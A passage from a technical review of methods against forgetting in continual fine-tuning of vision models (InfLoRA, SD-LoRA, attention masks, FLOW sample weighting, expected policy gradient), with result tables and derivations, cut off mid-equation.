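On CIFAR-100, where frozen features already do well, InfLoRA scored 86.5% and CODA-Prompt 86.6%. With the classifier alignment that SLCA uses, InfLoRA reached 79.8% on ten-task ImageNet-R, compared with 77.3% for SLCA. SLCA++ later reached the same accuracy by training the whole backbone slowly, without restricting the direction of updates.

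### Running out of free directions

In the three-number example, the old inputs left one free direction, (1, −1, 1), and learning the new task used it. The three inputs (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 1) now span the whole space. Any nonzero weight change alters the output for at least one of them, so this layer can't learn a further task without some forgetting.

A ViT-Base layer has 768 directions instead of three, but the same arithmetic applies because the protected subspace grows with each task and never shrinks. Liang and Li start with a looser threshold to slow this growth, and they found that the number of free directions stayed well above zero throughout training. Even with hundreds of free directions, though, what remains after the removal step may carry little information about the new classes if new photographs mostly use the same directions as old ones.

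InfLoRA becomes less accurate as the number of tasks grows. Liu and Chang (2025), in *LoRA Subtraction for Drift-Resistant Space in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, ran it on ImageNet-R split into 10, 25 and 50 tasks and got final accuracies of 75.0%, 69.1% and 60.5%. They attribute the drop to $M$ becoming outdated. The protection is slightly imperfect, so the early layers change and old images send different inputs to the later layers, while $M$ still describes the original inputs. To check for this drift, they measured how far the first task's class averages had moved in feature space. Under InfLoRA, the distance kept growing over 25 tasks.

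*Attention Retention for Continual Learning with Vision Transformers* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that InfLoRA's accuracy is 62.8% at 50 tasks and 42.2% at 100, with forgetting of 10.4 and 14.2 points. Leaks seem to be only part of the problem, because adding the forgotten points back gives an average accuracy just after learning of roughly 73% at 50 tasks and 56% at 100. The model therefore also learned new tasks less well with 100 tasks than with 50, either because it lacked room or because it confused classes that had never appeared in the same task.

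### Conflicting scores for plain LoRA

The value of restricting the direction of updates depends on how well plain LoRA performs without the restriction, and results for plain LoRA differ sharply between experiments. Zhang and colleagues included both methods in their 2026 paper on policy gradients. The table compares their final accuracies on ImageNet-R with the original ones.

| Experiment | Method | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
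|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and Li | InfLoRA | 77.5 | 75.7 | 71.0 |
| Liang and Li | Plain LoRA | 71.0 | 64.3 | 57.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | InfLoRA | 76.8 | 74.2 | 68.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Plain LoRA | 74.8 | 74.3 | 73.2 |

The two groups report similar scores for InfLoRA. A third set of runs, in *SD-LoRA* (Wu, Piao and colleagues, 2025), gave InfLoRA 77.0%, 74.8% and 69.9%. But the two groups' scores for plain LoRA over 20 tasks differ by 16 points. InfLoRA leads plain LoRA by 14 points in one experiment and trails it by nearly five in the other.

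Several differences in the set-up could explain this:

- **Head-first training.** Zhang and colleagues trained only the head for the first 30 of 50 epochs in each task. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this step alone added 13 points on ten-task ImageNet-R, more than the ten-point gap between the two plain LoRA scores at that length.
- **Starting values of the head.** Zhang and colleagues started the head from very small random numbers, with a standard deviation of 0.001. They note that the released code of earlier work had not controlled this.
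- **Size of the LoRA.** They trained a rank-4 LoRA in only the first five blocks, which leaves the other seven at their pretrained values. Liang and Li's InfLoRA changes all 12 blocks at rank 10.
- **Pretraining.** Their ViT had also trained on the ImageNet classes that ImageNet-R reuses, while Liang and Li's had trained only on ImageNet-21k.

Zhang and colleagues ran InfLoRA from its released code at rank 5, so it may not have had the same head-first phase. Head-first training is the most likely cause of the gap, but only an experiment that changed one setting at a time could confirm it. So far, there is strong evidence that restricting update directions works better than a LoRA that trains on large early errors from a new head, but only weak evidence that it works better than a LoRA that avoids those errors.

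### LoRA subtraction

Liu and Chang's own method avoids records of old inputs altogether. Before each new task, it takes the pretrained weights and subtracts the sum of all earlier LoRA updates from them:

$$\tilde W = W_0 - \sum_{j<t} B_j A_j$$

Earlier work on language and vision models had shown that subtracting a task's update makes a network perform worse on that task and changes little else. Liu and Chang run the new images through a network with the old tasks' updates subtracted and find the main directions of each layer's inputs. They then train the real network, projecting every Adam update onto those directions. Because the projection comes after Adam has computed its step, Adam's rescaling does not undo it.

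The reasoning is looser than InfLoRA's, since nothing forces these directions to be perpendicular to the old inputs. Liang and Li's ablation is another reason for doubt, because the main directions of the new inputs were the worst choice there. The results are still strong. On ImageNet-R, final accuracy was 74.7% with ten tasks and 72.1% with 50, while plain LoRA fell from 74.5% to 44.9%. The projection raised average accuracy over 50 tasks from 58.6% to 76.0%, but this comparison switches the whole projection on or off, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of the subtraction. A further loss term, which pushes new images away from the stored class averages of old tasks, added another 1.9 points.

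### SD-LoRA

SD-LoRA separates the direction of each task's update from its size. Wu and colleagues divide each product $B_k A_k$ by its own length to get a pure direction $D_k$, and write the layer's weights as

$$W = W_0 + \alpha_1 D_1 + \alpha_2 D_2 + \dots + \alpha_t D_t$$

During task $t$, the network learns the new direction $D_t$ and all the sizes $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_t$, while the old directions stay fixed. A new task can therefore change the size of an old task's update but not its direction. Final accuracy on ImageNet-R was 79.2%, 77.3% and 75.3% over 5, 10 and 20 tasks. The lead over InfLoRA grew with the number of tasks, from about two points to more than five.

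Most of this performance comes from the first task. Wu and colleagues tested a version that learns one direction on the first task and then adjusts only its size. Its average accuracy over ten tasks was 80.6%, compared with 82.0% for the full method and 76.3% for a single LoRA whose direction kept changing. When they kept the old updates at fixed sizes, accuracy was 79.7%, so rescaling them helps. In the full method, the sizes of the early directions rose quickly during training, while those of later directions generally fell.

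To explain this, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the ViT separately on five tasks and found that the five resulting sets of weights were closer to one another than to the pretrained weights. The first task's update therefore moves the weights in roughly the direction the later tasks need. However, all five tasks came from ImageNet-R and share styles such as drawings and graffiti. A sequence such as cars, flowers, aircraft and birds may not share such a direction.

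### Attention drift

Lu and colleagues extend the idea of protecting old inputs to a ViT's attention. The class token's attention weights show which image patches contribute most to the final description. In a photograph of a cat, these might be the patches covering the head. They fine-tuned a ViT on ten tasks and compared its attention maps for first-task images with the maps from just after the first task. They define attention drift as the length of the difference between the two maps divided by the length of the original. Drift reached 25.9% with plain sequential fine-tuning and 6.0% with their method, ARCL-ViT.

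The method trains the query, key and value matrices of all 12 blocks directly, without LoRA. After each task, it records which patches the model attended to:

1. It runs the task's images through the network and multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers, after adding the identity matrix to each. The product traces how much each patch has contributed to the class token up to a given layer.
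2. It sorts the 196 patch scores and looks for the point where a steep rise levels off. For the scores 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, the threshold is 0.8, and three patches count as attended.
3. It builds a mask $M$ with 0 for the attended patches and 1 for the rest.

During the next task, the mask multiplies the gradient of the attention scores before that gradient reaches the weights. For the query matrix,

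$$\nabla W_q' = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\, X^\top (\nabla A \odot M)\, K$$

where $X$ holds the layer's input vectors, $A$ the attention scores before the softmax, $K$ the keys, $D$ is 768 and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The key and value matrices have similar formulas.

Adam's rescaling would undo much of the masking, since a gradient that the mask cuts to a fifth at every step would produce almost the same step as before. Lu and colleagues therefore let Adam compute its update $\Delta W$ from the full gradient and then shrink the result:

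$$\Delta W' = \frac{\nabla W'}{\nabla W} \odot \Delta W$$

If masking reduces a weight's gradient from 0.01 to 0.002, Adam's step shrinks in the same ratio, from 0.0001 to 0.00002. The ratio can also exceed 1. If a gradient of 0.01 is the sum of 0.05 from one patch and −0.04 from another, masking the second patch multiplies the step by five.

The ARCL-ViT experiments use a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The DomainNet sequence uses the 200 classes with the most images. Each cell gives final accuracy in percent, then forgetting in percentage points.

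| Sequence | Plain fine-tuning | ARCL-ViT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R, 10 tasks | 49.4 / 44.3 | 81.2 / 4.8 |
| ImageNet-R, 20 tasks | 39.6 / 54.0 | 79.4 / 6.6 |
| ImageNet-R, 100 tasks | 10.7 / 76.0 | 70.7 / 12.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 52.9 / 49.2 | 90.9 / 3.9 |
| DomainNet, 10 tasks | 44.1 / 59.4 | 83.9 / 7.0 |

The best earlier method in the comparison scored 78.6% on ten-task ImageNet-R and 90.6% on CIFAR-100. At 100 tasks, ARCL-ViT scored 28 points higher than InfLoRA.

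Part of the gap to plain fine-tuning comes from a weak baseline. Lu and colleagues' baseline scored only 49.4% on ten-task ImageNet-R, while SLCA's slow learner scored 71.8% before alignment with the same learning rates, 0.0001 for the backbone and 0.01 for the head. The baseline used Adam, which usually takes larger steps than SLCA's optimiser at the same rate.

The ablations raise a larger question about the explanation. One replaced the mask with a random mask covering the same number of patches, and another used a reversed mask that blocked the unattended patches.

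| Patches blocked | ImageNet-R accuracy | ImageNet-R forgetting | DomainNet accuracy | DomainNet forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4 | 44.3 | 44.1 | 59.4 |
| Random | 73.3 | 4.2 | 79.5 | 6.7 |
| Unattended | 69.6 | 7.6 | 76.1 | 9.5 |
| Attended | 81.2 | 4.8 | 83.9 | 7.0 |

Random masks gave three quarters of the accuracy gain on ImageNet-R and nearly nine tenths on DomainNet, and they forgot slightly less than the attention masks. Lu and colleagues suggest that the reversed mask helps because the unattended patches of one class overlap with the attended patches of another. A simpler possibility is that any mask, combined with the rescaling, shortens the updates, and that this accounts for most of the reduction in forgetting. Measuring how far the weights moved would show whether this is right, but Lu and colleagues report no such measurements.

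The choice of patches matters for learning. Just after training on new ImageNet-R tasks, the model was about eight points more accurate on them with attention masks than with random ones. The reason is less clear. Lu and colleagues average the masks over the images of each class and over earlier tasks, so the final mask marks positions in the frame, such as the centre, rather than particular objects. It weakens the gradient at those positions whatever the new image shows there.

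The choice of threshold mattered more than how attention was traced. Blocking a fixed 20% of patches gave 76.7% on ImageNet-R, 4.5 points less than the adaptive threshold. Using each layer's raw attention instead of the product over layers lowered the result by only 0.8 points.

### Updating a few weights in CLIP

Selective parameter update (SPU) trains only a small set of weights that matter to the new task. *Overcoming Generic Knowledge Loss with Selective Parameter Update* (Zhang, Janson and colleagues, 2023) applies it to CLIP, an image-text model. SPU selects weights only from the first layer of the small network that follows attention in each transformer block. It averages the gradient over a sample of new images and trains the 10% of that layer's weights with the largest averages, about 3% of the whole model. Small changes to these weights lower the new loss most, so the model should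 need to change less. The method also replays stored images equal to about 4% of each dataset.

The researchers split six datasets, including ones of aircraft, cars, birds and traffic signs, into ten tasks each. SPU raised average accuracy by 21.3 points over the original CLIP and lowered accuracy on ImageNet, the control, by 0.94 points. Fine-tuning all the weights with the same replay memory raised average accuracy by 18.5 points but lowered ImageNet accuracy by 17.6. SPU's largest ImageNet loss, about two points, came after training on CIFAR-100, whose everyday classes overlap most with ImageNet's. This resembles the contextual forgetting that Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues found in a ViT.

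As with the attention masks, choosing weights at random protected old abilities at least as well as choosing them by gradient score. Training a random 10% of the same layers lowered ImageNet accuracy by only 0.04 points but gained 17.7 points on the new tasks, 3.6 fewer than SPU. The gradient scores therefore help the model learn new tasks, while limiting which weights can change protects old abilities. Raising the share of trainable weights to 50% kept the drop in ImageNet accuracy at 0.95 points but increased forgetting within the new sequence from 4.5 to 7.8 points. The choice of layer thus seems to matter more for protecting pretrained knowledge than the number of trainable weights.

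*Sparse Tuning Enhances Plasticity in PTM-based Continual Learning*, by Zhang, Fan and colleagues, introduces MIST, a more recent method that uses even smaller updates. MIST selects the 5% of weights most sensitive to a loss that groups images of the same class together. At each step it discards the gradients of a random 90% of those, so only 0.5% of the network's weights change. After this short phase, it freezes the backbone again and an existing method takes over. Adding MIST to SimpleCIL, which uses frozen class means and beat several prompt methods, gained 17.9 points on ImageNet-R and 15.7 on cars.

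## Giving easy images more weight

The methods in the last three sections limit how far the model's weights move, or in which direction. Another way to change an update is to change how much each training image contributes to it. *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues, 2025) introduces FLOW (Fine-tuning with Pre-trained Loss-Oriented Weighting), which gives each image in the new dataset a fixed weight based on the pretrained model's loss on it. The images with the lowest loss get the most weight. FLOW needs only the pretrained model and the new dataset, so it can be used in the common case where only the original developer has the pretraining images.

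### From losses to weights

Write $\ell_i$ for the pretrained model's loss on image $i$. The weight of the image is

$$w_i = e^{-\ell_i/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is the median loss over the new dataset. An image with a tenth of the median loss has a weight of 0.90, an image at the median has 0.37, and an image with three times the median loss has 0.05. The easiest of the three counts 18 times as much as the hardest. FLOW computes the weights once and keeps them for the whole of fine-tuning.

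The formula solves a small optimisation problem. Sanyal and colleagues want weights that favour images with a low loss but don't pile up on a few of them. They therefore look for weights $\pi_i$ that add up to one and minimise

$$\sum_i \pi_i \ell_i + \tau \sum_i \pi_i \log \pi_i$$

The first sum alone would put all the weight on the single easiest image. The second sum is the negative entropy of the weights, which is lowest when they are all equal. To find the minimum under the constraint, add a multiplier $\nu$ times $(\sum_i \pi_i - 1)$ and set the derivative with respect to each $\pi_i$ to zero:

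$$\ell_i + \tau(1 + \log \pi_i) + \nu = 0$$

Solving for $\pi_i$ gives $e^{-\ell_i/\tau}$ times a constant that is the same for every image. A very large $\tau$ makes the weights nearly equal, and a very small one puts nearly all the weight on the easiest images.

If the correct class has probability $p$, the weight can also be written as $p^{1/\tau}$, which is $p$ when the median loss $\tau$ is 1. In that case, weighting cuts the badly predicted tulip's pull on its correct logit from 0.98 to 0.02 and the well-predicted tulip's from 0.10 to 0.09, so the badly predicted tulip now has the weaker effect. A mislabelled photograph also has a high loss, so FLOW gives it little weight.

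FLOW weights each image by its loss relative to the median, so in an easy dataset a hard image can get almost no weight. Suppose the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.90 for nine images in ten and 0.02 for the tenth. The median loss is then 0.105, and the tenth image's loss is 37 times as high. Its weight is less than a trillionth, so it has almost no effect on fine-tuning.

### A loss for classes the head has never seen

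A head trained on ImageNet has no rows for 196 car models, so the pretrained network has no loss on a photograph of one. FLOW handles this in four steps:

1. It freezes the pretrained backbone and trains a new head with the ordinary, unweighted loss.
2. It computes each training image's loss with this head and turns the losses into weights.
3. It fine-tunes the backbone and the head together with the weighted loss.
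4. It freezes the new backbone and trains the head again without weights.

An easy image is therefore one that a linear head can already classify from the pretrained features. The last step lets the head learn from the hard images too, although they have had little effect on the backbone.

The first step is also a form of head-first training, which may reduce forgetting by itself. Sanyal and colleagues did not compare their method with head-first training without the image weights, so their results don't show how much of the benefit comes from those weights.

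### One transfer from ImageNet

Sanyal and colleagues took a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Flowers, Cars, Caltech-101 (101 kinds of object) and Dogs (120 breeds). Each run used only one of these datasets, so the experiments measure a single transfer, not a long sequence of tasks. Before retesting on ImageNet, they restored the old head and the old batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the feature maps. The scores therefore apply only when the system knows which task an image belongs to.

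One of the comparison methods is WiSE-FT, from *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021). It fine-tunes normally and then averages the pretrained weights $\theta_0$ and the fine-tuned weights $\theta_1$:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

The original experiments found that accuracy stays high along the straight line between the two sets of weights. Sanyal and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 because tuning it would require pretraining data. This halves the distance from the pretrained weights and, by the quadratic estimate, cuts the rise in the old loss to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

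The table gives accuracy in percent. "Target" is the mean over the six new datasets.

| Method | ResNet-18, ImageNet | ResNet-18, target | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-50, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 69.8 | – | 79.0 | – |
| Standard fine-tuning | 19.6 | 89.1 | 36.9 | 91.8 |
| Head only | 69.8 | 73.6 | 79.0 | 76.5 |
| Pull towards the old weights | 34.8 | 88.1 | 44.8 | 91.6 |
| WiSE-FT | 54.2 | 80.2 | 61.7 | 81.4 |
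| FLOW | 65.2 | 83.9 | 76.1 | 86.3 |
| FLOW, then WiSE-FT | 68.7 | 74.0 | 78.3 | 73.8 |

FLOW lost 4.6 points of ImageNet accuracy on ResNet-18 and 2.9 on ResNet-50, compared with 50 and 42 for standard fine-tuning. Its target accuracy was just over five points lower than standard fine-tuning's on each network. FLOW also beat WiSE-FT on both ImageNet and target accuracy.

Sanyal and colleagues report that FLOW improves WiSE-FT, raising the average of the two accuracies by more than four points, but the combination is three to five points worse than FLOW alone. On the ResNet-50, its accuracy is lower than that of training only the head, both on ImageNet and on the new datasets. FLOW already keeps the weights close to their starting point, so moving them halfway back, as WiSE-FT does, removes much of what the model learned. In language models, FLOW gave small gains when combined with LoRA or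 with a pull towards the old weights.

The averages hide large differences between datasets. These are the ResNet-18 results in percent:

| Dataset | Target, head only | Target, standard | Target, FLOW | ImageNet, standard | ImageNet, FLOW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3 | 96.2 | 88.3 | 19.9 | 69.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1 | 83.4 | 79.0 | 0.4 | 52.6 |
| Flowers | 87.2 | 92.5 | 90.0 | 6.5 | 67.8 |
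| Caltech-101 | 91.2 | 94.0 | 93.1 | 34.2 | 68.3 |
| Dogs | 78.5 | 80.5 | 86.2 | 56.4 | 67.8 |
| Cars | 43.2 | 87.9 | 67.2 | 0.2 | 65.7 |

On Cars, FLOW scored 21 points below standard fine-tuning. The pretrained features fit this dataset worst, as the head-only score of 43.2% shows, so the backbone has the most to learn. On Dogs, FLOW beat standard fine-tuning by almost six points. The Dogs images come from ImageNet, so the pretrained features already fit them and staying close to those features helps.

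The size of the advantage is uncertain because Sanyal and colleagues chose each method's learning rate by target accuracy alone. The rates they chose for standard fine-tuning ranged from 0.0005 to 0.05, and some of that method's forgetting may come from a high rate, as in the slow-learner experiments.

The weights also shorten the steps. They are all below 1 and the method does not rescale them, so with plain gradient descent they act partly like a lower learning rate. The three example weights of 0.90, 0.37 and 0.05 average 0.44. On Cars with the ResNet-50, FLOW gave a better trade-off than training on a random 10% to 50% of the images, which suggests that shorter steps do not explain the whole benefit. Sanyal and colleagues do not report how far the weights moved.

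### Why learning stalls in one direction

A linear model shows what the weighting does to the path of training. Let the correct output for an input $x$ be $\theta_{\text{old}} \cdot x$ on the old task and $\theta_{\text{new}} \cdot x$ on the new one, and let $e = \theta_{\text{old}} - \theta_{\text{new}}$. Fine-tuning starts at $\theta_{\text{old}}$, so the pretrained model's squared error on a new example is $(e \cdot x)^2$, and the example's weight is

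$$w(x) = e^{-(e \cdot x)^2/\tau}$$

The weight FLOW gives an input depends only on the size of the input's component along $e$, the direction in which the two tasks disagree. If $e = (1, 0)$, the input (0.1, 2) has an error of 0.01 and keeps nearly its full weight, but it carries almost no information about the difference between the tasks. The model would learn a great deal from the input (2, 0.1), which has an error of 4, but FLOW gives it almost no weight.

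Gradient descent moves along a direction at a speed proportional to the average squared size of the weighted inputs in that direction. If the inputs are Gaussian with the same spread in every direction, this average is 1 without weighting. With FLOW it is $\mu^3$ along $e$ and $\mu$ along every direction at right angles to $e$, where

$$\mu = \sqrt{\frac{\tau}{\tau + 2\lVert e \rVert^2}}$$

The median of the squared error is $0.455\,\lVert e \rVert^2$ in this case, so the median rule gives $\mu = 0.43$. Learning along $e$ then runs at 8% of its normal speed, and the model has nothing to learn in the other directions.

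The weighting delays forgetting but doesn't prevent it. The weighted loss has the same minimum as the unweighted one, because $\theta_{\text{new}}$ fits every example exactly. Sanyal and colleagues compare the two methods at learning rates that correct for the general slowdown by a factor of $\mu$. At these rates, ordinary fine-tuning reaches $\theta_{\text{new}}$ in one step in this simplest case, while FLOW still has 36% of the distance to go after five steps and less than 2% after twenty. The weighting therefore protects against forgetting in this model only if training stops early enough.

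In this simplest case the path from $\theta_{\text{old}}$ to $\theta_{\text{new}}$ is also a straight line, so FLOW and ordinary gradient descent with a small learning rate both pass through the same points as weight averaging. Sanyal and colleagues therefore also analyse inputs whose component along $e$ is correlated with one other direction. The slowest direction then tilts slightly away from $e$, and FLOW can reach points off the line. They show that the total error of FLOW on the two tasks, at its best settings, is no higher than that of the best weight average. Finding those settings would require data from the old task, which the method assumes is unavailable.

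### The case for hard images

Researchers who want to speed up training have usually given hard images more weight, because well-predicted images barely change the model and computing their gradients wastes time. Loshchilov and Hutter proposed in 2015 to pick high-loss examples more often for training batches, and Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick trained object detectors on the hardest examples in 2016. A related method, distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the loss under the least favourable weighting of the examples. With the same entropy term as FLOW, its weights are $e^{+\ell_i/\tau}$, where $\ell_i$ is now the current model's loss. An image with three times the median loss then counts 18 times as much as an image with a tenth of it.

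Favoring hard images and favoring easy ones have different aims. A network trained from scratch has no earlier abilities to protect, so the size of an update matters only for the new task. But the reason for favoring hard images is also the main objection to FLOW, because hard images contain most of the new information.

Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, support this objection with experiments on language models that had to learn facts about invented authors. Qwen3-4B scored 83.5% on questions about these authors after standard fine-tuning, but 77.5% with FLOW. FLOW reduced forgetting only slightly, with average performance on four general benchmarks falling by 8.0 points, compared with 9.6 for standard fine-tuning. With Llama-3-8B, FLOW learned less than standard fine-tuning and forgot more, losing 12.2 points compared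 with 9.0. When nearly all the new data is unfamiliar, the median loss is itself high, so giving more weight to the easier half doesn't keep the model close to where it started.

Their alternative, FINCH, treats all the examples in a batch alike and changes the learning rate. They prove that for small steps, the rise in the old loss at each step is at most roughly

$$C\,\eta\,\sqrt{L}$$

where $L$ is the loss on the current batch and $C$ is a constant. FINCH therefore sets $\eta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$, so a batch with four times the loss has half the learning rate. It scored 83.3% on the author questions with Qwen3-4B and left the general benchmarks unchanged on average (+0.1 points). With Llama-3-8B it scored 84.3% and lost 1.2 points on the benchmarks.

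The bound is loose for classifiers. FINCH would give the badly predicted tulip a learning rate six times lower than the well-predicted one, but the badly predicted tulip's gradient is about ten times larger, so its step would still be longer. Prashant and colleagues tested no image models. Their proof assumes plain gradient descent, but their experiments use AdamW.

### Later tests on images

FLOW assumes that a single early measurement can capture how difficult an image is. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (Daga and Ramu, 2026) provides some evidence on this. The study fine-tuned a ResNet-18 and a small ViT on retinal scans and on birds, and recorded which training images each network got right after every epoch. Some images were stable, and others switched between right and wrong. An image's loss after five epochs with a frozen backbone predicted how unstable it would be in a different run,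 but only moderately (rank correlations of 0.29 to 0.43). The convolutional network and the ViT also had trouble with different images, so each architecture would need its own weights. None of the schemes Daga and Ramu tried for showing some images more often than others beat uniform sampling.

*DRIVE* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reran FLOW on both ResNets. The table gives the percentage points of ImageNet accuracy lost after fine-tuning on each dataset.

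| Network and dataset | Standard, original | Standard, rerun | FLOW, original | FLOW, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 49.8 | 35.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 69.4 | 66.5 | 17.1 | 16.7 |
| ResNet-18, Flowers | 63.3 | 64.5 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 62.1 | 50.1 | 0.8 | 5.0 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 43.1 | 77.6 | 3.9 | 19.3 |
| ResNet-50, Flowers | 18.0 | 73.4 | 0.4 | 7.7 |

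The ResNet-18 results held up well in Liu and colleagues' rerun. On the ResNet-50, FLOW lost several times more ImageNet accuracy than in the original experiments, though still far less than standard fine-tuning. The standard fine-tuning baseline varied even more, losing 18 points after training on Flowers in one set of runs and 73 in the other. The rerun is also not fully independent. Its figures for the method that pulls weights towards their old values match the original ones almost digit for digit, which suggests that Liu and colleagues did not run that method again.

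When tested on the 10% of images with the highest pretrained loss, the ResNet-50 did poorly after FLOW and well after standard fine-tuning, as expected from the objection about hard images.

Their own method, DRIVE, combines FLOW's preference with its opposite:

$$w_i \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{-\lambda\,\ell_i^{\text{pre}} + (1-\lambda)\,\ell_i^{\text{now}} + \eta\,d_i}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\ell_i^{\text{pre}}$ is the pretrained model's loss on the image and $\ell_i^{\text{now}}$ is the current model's loss. The term $d_i$ is large if the image's features are unlike those of other recent images, and $\eta$ sets its strength. At $\lambda = 1$ the method gives easy images more weight, as FLOW does, and at $\lambda = 0$ it gives hard ones more weight. By default $\lambda$ falls from 1 to 0 during training, so that early training preserves the network's old abilities and later training focuses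 on the hard images.

Liu and colleagues also tried fixed values of $\lambda$ on the ResNet-50. Each cell gives ImageNet accuracy, then target accuracy, in percent.

| Setting | CIFAR-10 | Flowers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 30.0 / 97.2 | 6.7 / 92.7 |
| $\lambda = 0$ (hard images) | 61.8 / 97.1 | 72.0 / 93.7 |
| $\lambda = 0.4$ | 67.3 / 95.2 | 73.4 / 92.6 |
| $\lambda = 0.8$ | 73.0 / 94.2 | 75.4 / 91.7 |
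| $\lambda = 1$ (easy images) | 76.1 / 90.0 | 76.3 / 90.7 |
| $\lambda$ falling from 1 to 0 | 73.9 / 94.5 | 75.0 / 92.7 |

Giving easy images more weight protected ImageNet accuracy, as FLOW predicts. Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 increased ImageNet accuracy by 14 points after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 and by four after Flowers, but lowered target accuracy by seven and three points respectively. The falling schedule recovered most of the lost target accuracy but lowered ImageNet accuracy by one or two points.

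But the row for hard images makes it doubtful that easy images provide most of the protection. With $\lambda = 0$, the network kept 72.0% accuracy on ImageNet after training on Flowers, compared with 6.7% after standard fine-tuning. Neither term that remains at $\lambda = 0$ favours easy images, so something else must account for about 65 of the 70 points between standard fine-tuning and $\lambda = 1$ on Flowers. The diversity term and a different learning rate are two possible causes. A run with equal weights for all images and every other setting unchanged would show how much the choice of images contributes.

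## Replacing the cross-entropy loss

FLOW gives each image a fixed weight before fine-tuning starts. Changing the loss function can have a similar effect without stored weights, because the loss determines how strongly each image affects the model at every step. Most methods for continual fine-tuning learn the new task with cross-entropy and add some protection against forgetting, but Zhang and colleagues changed the cross-entropy loss itself in their 2026 paper on policy gradients.

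They start from the fact that experimenters score a classifier by counting its mistakes. The 0-1 loss does this by assigning 1 to a wrong answer and 0 to a right one. Gradient descent can't use it because a tiny change in the weights almost never changes an answer, so the slope is zero nearly everywhere. Cross-entropy is the usual smooth substitute.

### Classification as a one-step reward problem

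Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its actions. Zhang and colleagues treat each training image as a game with a single move. The model draws a class at random according to its own probabilities, and receives a reward $R_k$ of 1 if the drawn class $k$ is correct and 0 if it isn't. Its average reward is

$$J = \sum_k p_k R_k = p_y$$

because only the correct class $y$ earns anything. Policy gradient methods move the weights in the direction that raises this average. The classic one, REINFORCE, estimates the direction by drawing a single class $a$ and computing $R_a \nabla \log p_a$. For the badly predicted tulip, whose correct class has a probability of 0.02, 49 draws in 50 earn nothing and produce no gradient at all.

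Sampling makes sense for a robot or a game player, which can't know the reward of a move it didn't make. With a labelled image, the reward of every class is known in advance, so the average can be computed exactly:

$$\nabla J = \sum_k p_k R_k \nabla \log p_k = p_y \nabla \log p_y = \nabla p_y$$

Zhang and colleagues call this the expected policy gradient (EPG). It has the same average as REINFORCE without the noise from sampling. Written as a loss to minimise, it is $1 - p_y$. The cross-entropy gradient is $-\nabla \log p_y$, so for any single image

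$$g_{\text{EPG}} = p_y \, g_{\text{CE}}$$

Each image's gradient therefore points in the same direction under both losses and differs only in size. Replacing cross-entropy shrinks the gradient to a fiftieth for the badly predicted tulip and to nine tenths for a tulip predicted at 0.90.

Zhang and colleagues overstate their case when they say that EPG optimises the 0-1 loss directly. Their proof of equivalence covers a model that always gives one definite answer. With softmax probabilities, the average reward is the expected accuracy of a prediction drawn at random from those probabilities, whereas test accuracy depends only on the most probable class. If the correct class has a probability of 0.51 in one image and 0.99 in another, the 0-1 loss is zero for both, but the EPG loss is 0.49 for the first and 0.01 for the second. EPG is therefore another smooth substitute for the 0-1 loss, but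 unlike cross-entropy it has an upper limit.

### Undecided images pull hardest

Zhang and colleagues describe EPG as favouring images that the model already predicts confidently. That is true of the factor $p$, but the gradient also contains the prediction error, $1 - p$. The pull on the correct logit is the product of the two:

| Probability of the correct class | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
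|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, $1-p$ | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| EPG, $p(1-p)$ | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

An image's pull is largest at a probability of 0.5 and small near 0 and 1, so an image at 0.02 has the same influence as one at 0.98. EPG therefore learns mostly from images the model is undecided about.

This also separates EPG from FLOW. When the median loss is 1, FLOW's weight for an image is the pretrained model's probability for the correct label, so both methods give the image the same weight at the first step. FLOW then keeps that weight fixed, while EPG updates it to the current probability. Suppose the model learns from other tulips and its probability for the hard one rises from 0.02 to 0.30. The pull grows from 0.02 to 0.21 under EPG but falls to 0.014 under FLOW, because FLOW's weight is still 0.02 and the error is smaller.

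### Mean absolute error and wrong labels

The EPG loss is an old one in a new derivation. Mean absolute error adds up the differences between the predicted probabilities and the label, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others:

$$|1 - p_y| + \sum_{k \neq y} p_k = 2(1 - p_y)$$

This is EPG up to the factor of 2. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017) proved in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* that it tolerates wrong labels. Their condition is that the loss, summed over all $K$ possible labels of an image, equals a constant $C$ whatever the model predicts. For $1 - p$, $C = K - 1$.

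Now suppose that a fraction $\eta$ of the labels are wrong, spread evenly over the other classes. The expected loss on an image whose true class is $y$ becomes

$$(1-\eta)L_y + \frac{\eta}{K-1}(C - L_y) = \frac{C\eta}{K-1} + \left(1 - \frac{\eta K}{K-1}\right) L_y$$

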